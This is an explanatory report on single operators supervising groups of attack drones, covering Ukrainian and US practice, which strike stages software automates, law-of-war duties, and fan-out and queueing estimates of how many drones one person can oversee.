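# Human operators and autonomous drone swarms: attention, oversight and judgement in targeting

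## Why one operator is being asked to run many drones

In one-to-many control, one operator supervises several drones at once. The operator is the person who directs or supervises the drones during a mission, whether or not they fly them. Most units still work one-to-one. A pilot watches the video from a single aircraft, steers it by hand, and starts again with another when the flight ends. Kryzhanivska (2026) observed in *Why Drone Producers Should Invest in Training Operators* that people still conduct most drone operations, and that this is changing only gradually.

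The pressure for one operator to run many drones comes mainly from the war between Russia and Ukraine, where the supply of drones has outgrown the supply of people to fly them. The typical weapon there is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, agile, explosive-carrying aircraft that the pilot flies using video goggles. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, put Ukrainian output at 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, and the Ukrainian army's average use that year at more than 200,000 drones a month. The US Army has the same gap, though with far fewer drones. In September 2026, the colonel who directs its drone programme said the army had enough small attack drones for every squad but that training soldiers to fly them lagged behind, according to Halldale Group's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators*.

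### One strike, step by step

A strike has six steps: search, detection, identification, decision, attack, and assessment. When one person flies one drone, people do all six steps, though the same person rarely does them all.

Search means looking over an area for anything of military interest. In Ukraine, reconnaissance crews with their own drones usually do this. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, drew on interviews with Ukrainian units for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. He describes crews who first map where they have seen movement, then look more closely for command posts, weapons, ammunition stores and fighting positions, and mark these for attack. Detection means noticing that something is there, perhaps a warm patch under trees. Identification means determining what it is, such as whether a person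 is a soldier or a farmer, or whether a vehicle is working or wrecked. The reconnaissance crew makes a first identification, and the FPV pilot gets a second look as the drone closes in.

The next step is authorisation, the human decision that permits one or more engagements. An engagement is a single use of force against a single target. Depending on the unit and the target, either the pilot or a commander watching the same video may hold that authority. The pilot then steers the drone to impact, correcting for wind and target movement. Assessment, the check on what the strike hit and whether it worked, normally needs another drone overhead because the first drone's video ends at impact.

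RBC-Ukraine's *Від симулятора до фронту*, a report on Ukrainian operator schools, lists weather, terrain, the route, jamming, and the actions of friendly and enemy units among the things a pilot must weigh while flying. Some of this work is steering and some is judgement about a target, and under one-to-one control the same person does both at the same time. The case for one-to-many control depends on separating the two.

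The law of war attaches to the judgement. Three of its rules matter most:

- **Distinction** requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack when the civilian harm an attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions** are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. They include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means that reduce harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

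Distinction applies mainly to identifying the target, and proportionality mainly to the decision to attack. The duty to take precautions applies throughout the sequence, until no one can stop the weapon.

### Autonomy, loops and swarms

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person steering it. It varies by task, so one drone can have it for navigation but not for choosing targets. Terminal guidance software, for example, steers a drone over the last stretch to its target but does not choose the target.

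A system with a person *in the loop* waits for approval before it acts, while a system with a person *on the loop* acts unless the person stops it. An operator who is distracted for half a minute therefore delays an in-the-loop system but lets an on-the-loop system proceed. The terms apply only to specific steps, so a drone can fly its whole route with a person on the loop and still need a person in the loop to approve a strike. When software proposes a target for a person to accept or reject, the proposal is called a nomination.

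"Swarm" is used loosely, but its useful meaning is a group of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists used this definition in an earlier article, which did not count the formations then in use as swarms because operators had programmed them in advance or controlled them remotely, and the drones neither communicated with one another nor adapted. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* instead defines a swarm by the absence of continuous human steering and the ability to identify targets. The two definitions give different results for Operation Spiderweb, the 2025 Ukrainian attack on Russian bomber bases. Ukrainian operators piloted those drones remotely, and software trained on images of the aircraft took over when the signal lagged or failed. The drones therefore met much of the second definition, but a drone's ability to find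 a bomber by itself doesn't show that it shares information with other drones.

Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at RUSI, argues in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) that "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" best describes current technology. A swarm in the strict sense would be a collectively intelligent group that reacts to new situations on its own. Tollast writes that developers have demonstrated something close to that in live-fire trials, but nobody has used it on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Existing software does let one person direct many vehicles. With one mission-planning application, for example, a single operator sends out tens of long-range drones. Tollast worries that planners who hold out for the intelligent swarm will overlook gains that are available now.

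*The Economist* uses the word "swarm" more readily than Tollast. Its article *Stronger together* (2026) describes levels of swarming, the lowest of which is a simple rule that keeps two weapons from going for the same target, and reports that several Ukrainian suppliers already field such systems on a small scale. One group consisted of a scout and two bombers under a single operator. The article also cites Ukrainian analysts who think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the radio networks that let drones share data are hard to enlarge. The disagreement with Tollast is mostly about vocabulary, but it matters to the operator whether the drones coordinate, because if they don't, the operator must keep track of which one is going where and which target remains.

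### How scarce are operators?

The manpower argument starts with crew size, and the published figures vary enormously because they count different things. According to *Stronger together*, even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain, unless it follows a programmed path. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* describes a crew of two that shot down 23 Russian attack drones in one engagement. In RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), Richard Drake estimates that each older, larger drone needs 150 to 200 people for sustained operations, including maintenance, piloting and targeting crews. Drake gives no source for this estimate, and it is of little use for judging how many people a quadcopter in a trench needs.

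Most people in a drone force do not fly drones. Tollast points out that drivers, communications specialists, bomb assemblers, electronic-warfare staff and engineers support each operator, which makes headcounts of drone forces misleading. One-to-many control reduces the number of pilots per drone, but five drones still need about as much battery loading and warhead assembly as before. A force that goes from one drone per pilot to five should therefore not expect to need only a fifth as many people.

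Training time is less of an obstacle than is sometimes argued. Drake puts it at three to four weeks for an operator of traditional remotely piloted weapons, again without a source. Ukrainian figures run longer. RBC-Ukraine reports courses of two to six weeks, after instructors have taught basic flying in a matter of days. In Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*, instructors at an army training centre say that qualification takes 39 days on a small commercial quadcopter, 40 to 45 on a heavy bomber drone and close to two months on an FPV. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026), which draws on interviews with trainers and manufacturers in Ukraine, gives the fullest account of the whole path. A recruit spends 51 days in basic military training and five weeks at a drone centre. Those who join the Azov Corps then take the unit's own course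 for three or four weeks, so they train for fifteen or sixteen weeks in total before they begin to shadow a crew at the front.

Four months of training is not long by military standards, but units have trouble releasing people for it. An adviser at Come Back Alive, a Ukrainian foundation that supports the army, told RBC-Ukraine that commanders say they need trained people but will not let a soldier go for a month and a half. Soldiers who complete the training are not necessarily good pilots. Kryzhanivska writes that experienced operators routinely fly FPV missions of 15 to 25 kilometres, while a novice may struggle to fly the same type of drone a few kilometres. Many of the people Matlack and Gill interviewed put the pilot's share of a mission's success at up to 80%. That figure is an estimate, and some of those who gave it make drones and sell training with them, but it is consistent with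 the gap in range that Kryzhanivska describes.

It is hard to establish how many drone operators Ukraine has. Tollast puts the number trained in the last year at 5,000. Matlack and Gill report that three civilian organisations alone have trained more than 250,000 personnel since 2022, but that total includes training in engineering, navigation, mission planning and countermeasures, and may count one soldier several times, so both figures may be right. The argument that operators are scarce depends on how many competent pilots are on duty on a given day, which neither source gives. Shares of the force are better known. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the separate branch for drones, make up 2.5% of military personnel and account for 35% of the enemy targets hit, according to the headline of Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*. Tollast estimates that the British Army's several hundred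 trained tactical drone operators make up less than half a percent of its force.

Operator losses are the third part. Drone operators in Ukraine are at risk, contrary to Molloy's description of drones as delivering lethal effects at no risk to the operator. Watling found Russian forces systematically locating Ukrainian drone pilots and striking them with artillery, glide bombs and drones. An FPV pilot has to stay put while flying, and a reconnaissance team's equipment can weigh 1.5 tonnes, so neither can leave quickly. Forces News, summarising a later RUSI report, named Russia's Rubicon Centre among the units that hunt operators. The only public casualty figure is low, however. DroneXL (2026), drawing on a profile in *The Economist*, gave a cumulative rate of 1% for the unit of Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces. That figure covers a prominent, well-equipped unit and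 does not separate pilots from support staff. The effect on where pilots are positioned is clearer. Watling reports that Russian strikes have pushed them back from the front, which shortens their reach, and most FPV kills now fall within three kilometres of the forward Ukrainian positions.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Drake argues in his commentary that human attention is the limit on cheap, expendable drones. When each operator controls one drone, he argues, every extra drone adds another video feed and another chain of decisions, so a mission breaks up into separate flights. He cites two RUSI analysts who found that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks to keep up with countermeasures. This makes the problem worse, because each update can mean retraining every pilot.

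Drake proposes that operators supervise drones instead of flying them. The operator sets objectives and limits, such as an area to search or a track to investigate, while software handles navigation and keeps the drones from colliding. The operator's remaining work is "authorising engagements and re-tasking the package". Drake expects three benefits. A force could grow without adding operators at the same rate. Fewer people would have to work near the front, where their radio signals reveal their position. And one small team could combine roles that once took several, using one drone to find a target, another to confirm it, a third to strike and a fourth to jam or act as a decoy.

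Drake sells systems of this kind. The byline of his commentary lists him only as a guest contributor, but according to RUSI's biographical page he has been managing director of Anduril UK, the British arm of an American defence technology company, since 2023. He told FlightGlobal that Anduril UK aims to perfect "one-to-many" autonomy with the company's own control software. He urges ministries to make operator workload and speed of re-tasking their buying criteria, and these are the measures on which his company hopes to compete.

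That is a reason to look for support from people with less to gain, and some comes from Ukrainian units. The clearest case is heavy bomber drones, whose targets can lie 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, more than 25 minutes' flight each way. Under one-to-one control, a pilot must stay with the drone throughout. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that one unit, Lasar's Group, now uses route-planning software to assign up to five bombers to a single pilot, who connects for a few minutes to line up each strike. One-to-one control wasted attention here, because it took up most of an hour of a skilled pilot's time for a few minutes of skilled work. Watling observes that Ukrainian drone operators see far more targets than they can hit, but this is weaker support because his interviewees also blamed a shortage of other weapons.

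Automation can also increase the number of people needed. An officer of a Ukrainian drone brigade told Euromaidan Press that launching interceptors automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and needs more staff. The bomber pilot's saving comes from long, empty transits, which are rare on a crowded stretch of front. Where automation does free a pilot from steering, a commander can have the pilot look longer at each target, or fly more drones and look at each target for about as long as before, or less. Saving manpower is a reason to choose more drones, but it does not determine how much of an operator's attention software should free, or which judgements it should leave to people.

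## Which tasks the software takes over and what is left for the operator

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Engineers can automate each stage to a different degree. In a drone strike, the stages might be pointing a camera at a road, recognising a lorry in the picture, choosing to attack it, and flying the drone into it.

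Each of the four stages has its own level of automation, so one drone can have up to four different levels. A homing missile, for example, is almost fully automated in acting, although a person has usually found and chosen its target. For deciding, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, which puts the person in the loop. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, which puts the person on the loop. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

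### One button, five drones

A demonstration by Auterion, a US-German drone software company, shows how far apart the stages can be. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of Katrina Manson's August report for the news agency, describes it in detail. Auterion set up the demonstration on a farm in Maryland, and the target was a working British tank from the Cold War that its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, had bought online.

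With a light movement of the remote control, the operator launched five small quadcopters carrying chalk instead of explosive. They formed a V, and the lead drone's camera sent back a picture of a tank. On a portable display, the operator enlarged the picture, selected five patches of pixels on the tank, lifted a red safety cover and pressed one button. From then on the drones flew by themselves. Each locked on to its own patch, and one after another they crossed the last 200 metres and hit the side of the tank. If the tank had moved, they would have followed it.

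Acting was almost entirely automated in this demonstration, but the operator did all of the deciding and most of the analysis, recognising the tank and picking the points to hit. The autonomous part was also short, since a small quadcopter flying at a moderate 20 metres a second covers 200 metres in ten seconds. The demonstration did not test identification, because the tank belonged to the company and stood in a field of young maize.

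An earlier Auterion test came closer to what an army would want from one-to-many control. In January 2026 the Pentagon released video of three of the company's drones using real explosives to destroy three inflatable tanks at a National Guard base in Florida. One operator authorised all three engagements at once. According to iHLS's *How Small Drones Are Learning to Strike Together*, the drones share their positions and target assignments, so if one fails, another can take over its target. A commander can disarm the whole group at any moment, but a drone that loses all communication continues to its assigned target. These two features conflict under jamming, because a drone that is cut off cannot receive the disarm command.

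### Flying, navigation and collision avoidance

Automation is most mature for keeping a drone in the air and on its route. In his commentary for RUSI, Tollast recalls that researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station in 2015. In a demonstration the following year, a fighter aircraft released about 100 small drones, which then flew together. With such software, the operator draws a route or an area, sets limits and steps in when something unexpected happens.

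Both sides in Ukraine jam satellite signals, but a drone can instead work out its position from what its camera sees of the ground. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) lists navigation without GPS among the narrow, predictable tasks for which machine learning is comparatively easy to build into a drone. The Vector, a reconnaissance drone from the German firm Quantum Systems, already navigates by camera and switches radio frequency by itself when an enemy jams the one in use. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that more than 500 Vector systems were in Ukrainian service by early 2025. According to Tollast, it is not technically difficult to make a group of drones change course or turn back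 when they meet jamming.

Software can also keep drones from hitting one another, but the drones must exchange positions, which takes radio capacity. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025), citing an article in The Wall Street Journal, reports that drones from the Ukrainian-founded company Swarmer at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. The operator has almost no part in collision avoidance. In Swarmer's system, the operator can transmit to the drones only once a minute, which is enough to give a drone a new task but far too slow to steer it, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, another summary of the Journal's reporting.

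Automated flight shortens training. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to operate a drone's autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Learning these features doesn't teach a soldier to plan a mission, read terrain or fly by hand when the software fails, so the finding is consistent with the months of training that Matlack and Gill describe.

Many uncrewed operations still use little of this automation. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, without infantry. CSIS notes that people steered all the machines remotely.

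### Searching, tracking and flagging possible targets

When several drones search an area, software can split the area into parts, give each drone a path, and redraw the paths if a drone drops out. Tollast describes experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2006 in which a ground computer fed data to a few drones so they could share the scanning for trouble. Each experiment took weeks to plan, but current products plan much faster and can replan during the mission. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Swarm control* describes software from the American company Scout AI that gives each air and ground vehicle its task in ordinary language. When one aircraft identifies the target vehicle, the software redirects the others to support it. Shared searching seems less common in combat, where Swarmer's usual mission has only one scout. The operator decides where to look and what to look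 for.

Tracking means following an object from one video frame to the next after a person or a program has picked it out. It works well on a slow vehicle in the open, and Auterion's drones depended on it for their final approach. CSIS reported that it still had trouble with fast-moving and camouflaged targets. The operator has to check that the software is still following the same object, especially after it has passed behind trees or among other vehicles.

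Software flags possible targets during the analysis stage. It compares shapes in the video with the images its developers trained it on, marks those that match, and may propose one as a nomination. According to CSIS, the software can recognise and lock on to an object at an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions, compared with 300 metres for earlier versions. These distances don't measure how often the software makes errors. CSIS adds that it needs constant retraining because the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys.

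Ukraine's defence ministry uses similar software in VEZHA, a system that streams video from its reconnaissance drones. The software moves feeds showing fighting or troop movements to the top of the list and feeds of empty fields to the bottom. As of early 2025, people still did most of the classifying and logging of what appeared in the videos. The ministry's team reserved automated detection for the footage people find hardest to interpret, such as low-resolution video from high altitude. It also found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single large one.

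A small, specialised model can fail when the surroundings change. In June 2026, companies in Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition for autonomous drone swarms, had to show that their drones could tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic scenario. Some of the drones nominated civilian white Chevrolet pickups outside the permitted area as targets. The Pentagon official who told Bloomberg about the test thought that the software had fallen back on earlier training, in which it had learned to identify white Toyota pickups in a desert. Human commanders rejected the nominations. Besides misidentifying the vehicles, the software ignored the boundary of the permitted area, an error that an ordinary coordinate check should have caught without any need for image recognition.

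Automatic recognition has reached combat. Meier told Bloomberg that drones with Auterion's technology had carried out hundreds of strikes in Ukraine in which software helped identify the target, and that a human commander always checks the target before the drone may attack. A representative of the Ukrainian armed forces said they could not comment. The Pentagon official described the people in the Swarm Forge trials as neither quite in the loop nor quite out of it, because a drone may find and attack a target autonomously but a commander confirms the choice. But if the drone has to wait for that confirmation, the commander is in the loop for that decision.

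### Assigning drones to targets

Swarmer's system is the best-documented case of software deciding in combat which of several drones attacks a target, and when. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, quoting the Wall Street Journal's September 2025 report, describes a common mission that used one reconnaissance drone and two bombers against a Russian trench. The operator set a zone in which to look for an enemy position and gave the command to engage. The reconnaissance drone mapped a route for the bombers, and the software then determined which one would release its bombs, and when. The choice depended on each bomber's distance from the target, remaining battery and remaining munitions.

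Choosing which drone attacks a target is a good task to automate. The drones already have the numbers needed to make the choice, the best answer changes from second to second, and a poor choice usually wastes time or a battery. If the person has already approved the target, it makes little legal difference which of two identical drones attacks it. The choice matters more if the drones carry different weapons, because it then affects how much harm is done to people nearby.

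More importantly, the Journal's account of Swarmer's missions does not make clear whether the operator gives the command to engage before or after the scout finds a target. If the command came first, the software would choose the target within an area a person had drawn, rather than a person seeing each target before ordering the strike. *Drone Swarms Go to War* says the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video, and can abort. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, told the Journal, "You set the target and the drones do the rest", which fits either version.

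The table compares the two systems with an ordinary FPV strike, stage by stage.

| Stage | Hand-flown FPV strike | Auterion's tank demonstration | Swarmer's trench mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Reconnaissance crew and pilot direct the cameras | Software holds the formation; operator enlarges the lead drone's picture | Scout drone searches a zone that the operator sets |
| Analysing it | Crew and pilot identify the target | Operator identifies the tank and selects five points | Software marks enemy positions |
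| Deciding | Pilot or commander authorises | Operator presses the button | Operator gives the command to engage; software picks the bomber and the moment |
| Acting | Pilot steers to impact | Software flies the last 200 metres | Software flies the drones and releases the bombs |

Swarmer's software also reduces the size of the crew. Cherevko says a mission needs three people (a planner, a navigator and an operator) instead of the conventional nine. If both figures refer to the usual mission with three drones, the ratio has fallen from three people per drone to one, which is a large reduction but not yet one person running many drones. Larger groups would need fewer people per drone if the crew stayed at three. Other units had used up to eight drones at a time, and the company had tested 25 and was preparing a test with 100.

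### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance belongs almost entirely to the acting stage. The pilot finds the target, flies towards it, marks it on the screen and hands control to the software. The software helps most when jamming cuts the radio link during the approach.

Published hit rates for drones without terminal guidance vary considerably. A Ukrainian official estimated in July 2024, according to The Christian Science Monitor, that most FPV units hit their target 30% to 50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%. The official predicted a rate of about 80% for drones with AI guidance. CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation, a term it uses to include the last stretch to the target, had raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit that once needed eight or nine drones per target often needed only one or two.

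The drone counts are about what those percentages imply. At a hit rate of 12%, a unit needs eight drones on average for one hit, and at 75% it needs 1.3. The improvement depends heavily on the pilot's earlier hit rate. CSIS's figure of three to four times holds for a pilot who previously hit 20% of the time. For one who hit 10%, the improvement would be at least sevenfold, and for the official's average units, at 30% to 50%, a rise to 80% is only 1.6 to 2.7 times. Terminal guidance therefore probably raises hit rates most for beginners and least for the experienced pilots on whom units now rely.

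Front-line reports are less favourable. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of an article in the American magazine, contrasts the developers' figure of 80% with mixed results reported by commanders, including one who led the Typhoon drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, which had tested such drones in the field. In the headline, human pilots rank above the software. Neither the official's estimate nor the CSIS figures come from a trial that compared similar pilots attacking similar targets with and without the software, and CSIS relied on interviews with officials and manufacturers. CSIS also found that Ukrainian forces accepted a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target, a looser standard than that of a skilled FPV pilot, who aims at one part of a vehicle.

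Terminal guidance has nonetheless spread. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Trench Art, a newsletter on military technology, has since described adoption as widespread and credited the software with largely solving the jamming problem for FPV drones. Meier said there had been 6,000 autonomous strikes with Auterion's technology in Ukraine by August 2026. None of these figures shows whether the operator chose the target well, since even a hit rate counts a strike on the wrong vehicle as a success.

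### Damage assessment

Software can assess damage by comparing video from before and after a strike. Scout AI's system ends a mission with such an assessment, and Swarmer's bombers keep attacking until the software detects that the target is destroyed. Developers have published far less about how well this works than about hit rates. Tollast still expects a need for damage assessment, ideally from high-definition video. Without a relay, such video can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres, though newer transmitters reach 10 kilometres or more.

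In Swarmer's system, the assessment also determines whether the drones drop another bomb. A mistake wastes munitions if the target is an empty vehicle, but if it is a trench, the drones could keep bombing soldiers who are too badly wounded to fight or who are trying to surrender. The law of war forbids attacks on both. A person who watches the video between releases can stop the attack, but an operator who has moved on to another group of drones may not be watching.

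### How widely armed forces use these systems

Alex Fink and James Westlake (2026) dispute Tollast's view that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. In *NATO Drones*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), they argue that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems and that the alliance should follow quickly. Swarmer's software, they write, has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They have a commercial interest, as they state in the article that "we develop these systems", and the partnership they give as an example is between Swarmer and an intelligence firm called Molfar.

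Their figure doesn't settle the dispute, because they don't say in how many missions several drones coordinated. The 100,000 missions took place over about 29 months, or some 3,400 a month. Even if each had used three drones, that would be about 10,000 drones a month, or 5% of the more than 200,000 a month that Molloy reports for the Ukrainian army in 2025. The comparison is rough because a bomber can be reused and an FPV drone usually can't.

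Other evidence fits a middle position. In the Journal's report, analysts called Swarmer's attacks the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat, and one officer's unit had used it more than a hundred times. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls coordinated swarms a battlefield staple, although the typical deployment it describes has three drones. In March 2025, CSIS still classed swarming as small-scale experiments. Auterion's drones act autonomously in Ukraine but one at a time, according to Bloomberg, and the company's swarm strikes have taken place in the United States. An Auterion representative told Janes (2026) in April that a joint venture planned to supply Ukraine with thousands of drones able to use its swarm software, but those drones may still fly alone. By late 2026, then, small groups that divide work among themselves had seen regular combat use, but large groups that react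 collectively to new situations had not, so Tollast is right about swarms in his strict sense.

Elsewhere most systems were still in trials. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reported in June 2026 that the French company Thales had begun flight tests of SwarmMaster, which is meant to let drones work together under a single operator. The same month, the Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics announced that it had demonstrated one operator controlling several aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. The Pentagon chose 27 participants for Swarm Forge, but by August it had not found one company that could do everything it needed and was counting on a "team of teams". Someone at one of the competing companies told Bloomberg that radio links could be hard to set up properly, and the Pentagon official said that giving drones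 enough computing power for AI remained difficult.

CSIS found no full autonomy across all four stages in Ukraine in early 2025. In a later report, Bondar concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous uncrewed system in combat, as The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* notes.

### Routine work for the machine, judgement for the person

Developers describe much the same division of labour, with software doing the routine work and people making the judgements. In Auterion's account of its live-fire test, the operator assigned objectives and authorised force, while software handled navigation, formation, separation and terminal guidance. Fink and Westlake have the operator confirm the target and make the final decision on whether to engage. Representatives of Quantum Systems told CSIS that ethical considerations and final decisions should remain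 under direct human control.

Giving routine work to the software and judgements to the operator is a reasonable starting point, and most tasks are easy to classify. Collision avoidance, for example, is routine, while authorisation is a judgement. But some routine work determines what the operator gets to judge. A commander who looks only at flagged objects can reject a white pickup that the software wrongly flagged, but will never see an ambulance or school bus that it failed to mark beside a real target. When VEZHA moves a quiet video feed to the bottom of the list, people are less likely to look at it.

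The technology does not enforce the principle either. Meier told Bloomberg that the whole sequence could already run without a person. He wants Auterion to be able to supply that capability to customers who ask for it, and he regards its use as "a political decision" that the company will not interfere with.

The Pentagon has built the same division of labour into a programme for controlling mixed fleets. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the US military, opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. DIU (2026) defined this as software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, wanted people to state effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language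 instead of clicking through menus. He called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* reports that operators already use Anduril's Lattice for part of this job, giving autonomous systems high-level tasks, and suggests that Shield AI's Hivemind could also support an orchestrator.

On 19 November 2026, the Pentagon announced progress on software intended to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, as Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported. Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who works on the department's uncrewed systems, said that the new capabilities would cut operator workload. The department had not yet published measurements to support this and will release the results when the challenge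 ends. Plain-language commands should make it quicker to give a fleet its tasks, but the operator will still need time to check how the software has interpreted the commands.

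## The arithmetic of how many drones one person can supervise

How many drones one operator can supervise depends on how long each drone can go without attention and how long it then keeps the operator busy. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) defined neglect time as the average time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. They defined interaction time as the average time the person must then spend on the robot to return it to peak performance.

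### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), had already combined the two into fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. While one drone flies unattended, the operator can deal with others. The number of others is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, and adding the original drone gives the total:

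fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a drone can fly alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, fan-out is 10. If better software lets the drone fly alone for 18 minutes and cuts the attention it needs to 30 seconds, fan-out rises to 37.

The reciprocal of fan-out is the share of the operator's time that one drone takes. In the first example that share is a tenth, so ten drones take all of the operator's time. Fan-out is therefore the number of drones at which utilisation, the share of an operator's time spent on tasks that demand attention, reaches 100%, leaving no time for anything unexpected.

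Fan-out also depends on the threshold for acceptable performance. If the operator accepts poorer performance, the same drones have a longer neglect time, so one person can supervise more of them. Olsen and Goodrich noted that merely slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next point where it needs help.

Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Goodrich divided it into choosing which robot to attend to, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into a command. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows. Olsen and Goodrich thought understanding each robot's situation was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Stephen Wood found the gains from adding robots levelled off at about eight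 in a simulated search task. Some of the tasks in the 2014 paper's own tests showed no such plateau.

### When drones have to wait

The fan-out formula works only if the drones need the operator at different times. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn manual tasks, estimates from measurements on a single robot that ten robots would occupy a shared operator for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. In the most demanding task, one robot needed 42 seconds of help in about 23 minutes. If three of the ten robots needed that help at the same moment, the last would wait 84 seconds, even though the operator is free more than two-thirds of the time.

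Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula. They distinguished three kinds:

- A drone waits while the operator works out what to do about it. This is already part of interaction time.
- A drone waits in a queue while the operator deals with another one.
- A drone waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this to a loss of situation awareness, meaning the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next.

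The waits in the queue and the unnoticed waits go into the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 9 minutes of neglect time and 1 minute of interaction time, a single minute of waiting cuts fan-out from 10 to 5.5.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulation in which 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four drones attacking air defences. Waits caused by the operator failing to notice that a drone needed attention averaged 264 seconds, while waits in a queue averaged 35. Failure to notice accounted for 63% of all waiting time in an easy scenario and 72% in a busier one. In the busier scenario, including the waits lowered the calculated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator plan. The smallest reduction, 36%, came with an on-the-loop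 design, in which the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell meant the new formula to give an upper limit, not a prediction.

A more recent study, *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. It used fan-out to calculate a theoretical best fleet size for a simulated building inspection, and found that six pilots knew less about the state of their drones with 10 or 15 than with five.

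The formula also requires the drones to be identical and independent. Crandall and colleagues count robots as independent if no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. A swarm whose drones coordinate meets neither condition. Coordination can help the operator, since one drone may take over while another waits, but it can also hurt, since one drone waiting for the operator may hold up the whole group.

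For mixed fleets, Crandall and colleagues offer a test instead of a formula. Each drone's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. If an older model that can fly alone for only 2 minutes joins the drones with a fan-out of 37, the operator has time in those 2 minutes for only four of the better drones, at 30 seconds each, and the fleet shrinks from 37 to five. The test is stricter than it needs to be because it has the operator visit every drone in turn. An operator who returned to the weak drone more often than to the rest could supervise many more, but only if the drones needed attention at scheduled times.

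### Targeting decisions as a queue

Fan-out counts all interventions alike, whether the operator is correcting a route or approving a strike. Targeting decisions need a separate count, because better flight software does not shorten them. Suppose each drone raises one targeting decision every 10 minutes and a careful review takes 45 seconds on average. One drone then takes up 7.5% of a reviewer's time.

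In the simplest model of a queue, decisions arrive at random and review times vary at random around their average, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The mean wait before a review begins is then:

mean wait = review time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

The wait grows slowly at first and then very fast, as the table shows.

| Drones | Decisions per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait before review |
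|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 30% | 19 seconds |
| 8 | 48 | 60% | 68 seconds |
| 9 | 54 | 68% | 93 seconds |
| 12 | 72 | 90% | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
| 13 | 78 | 98% | 29 minutes |
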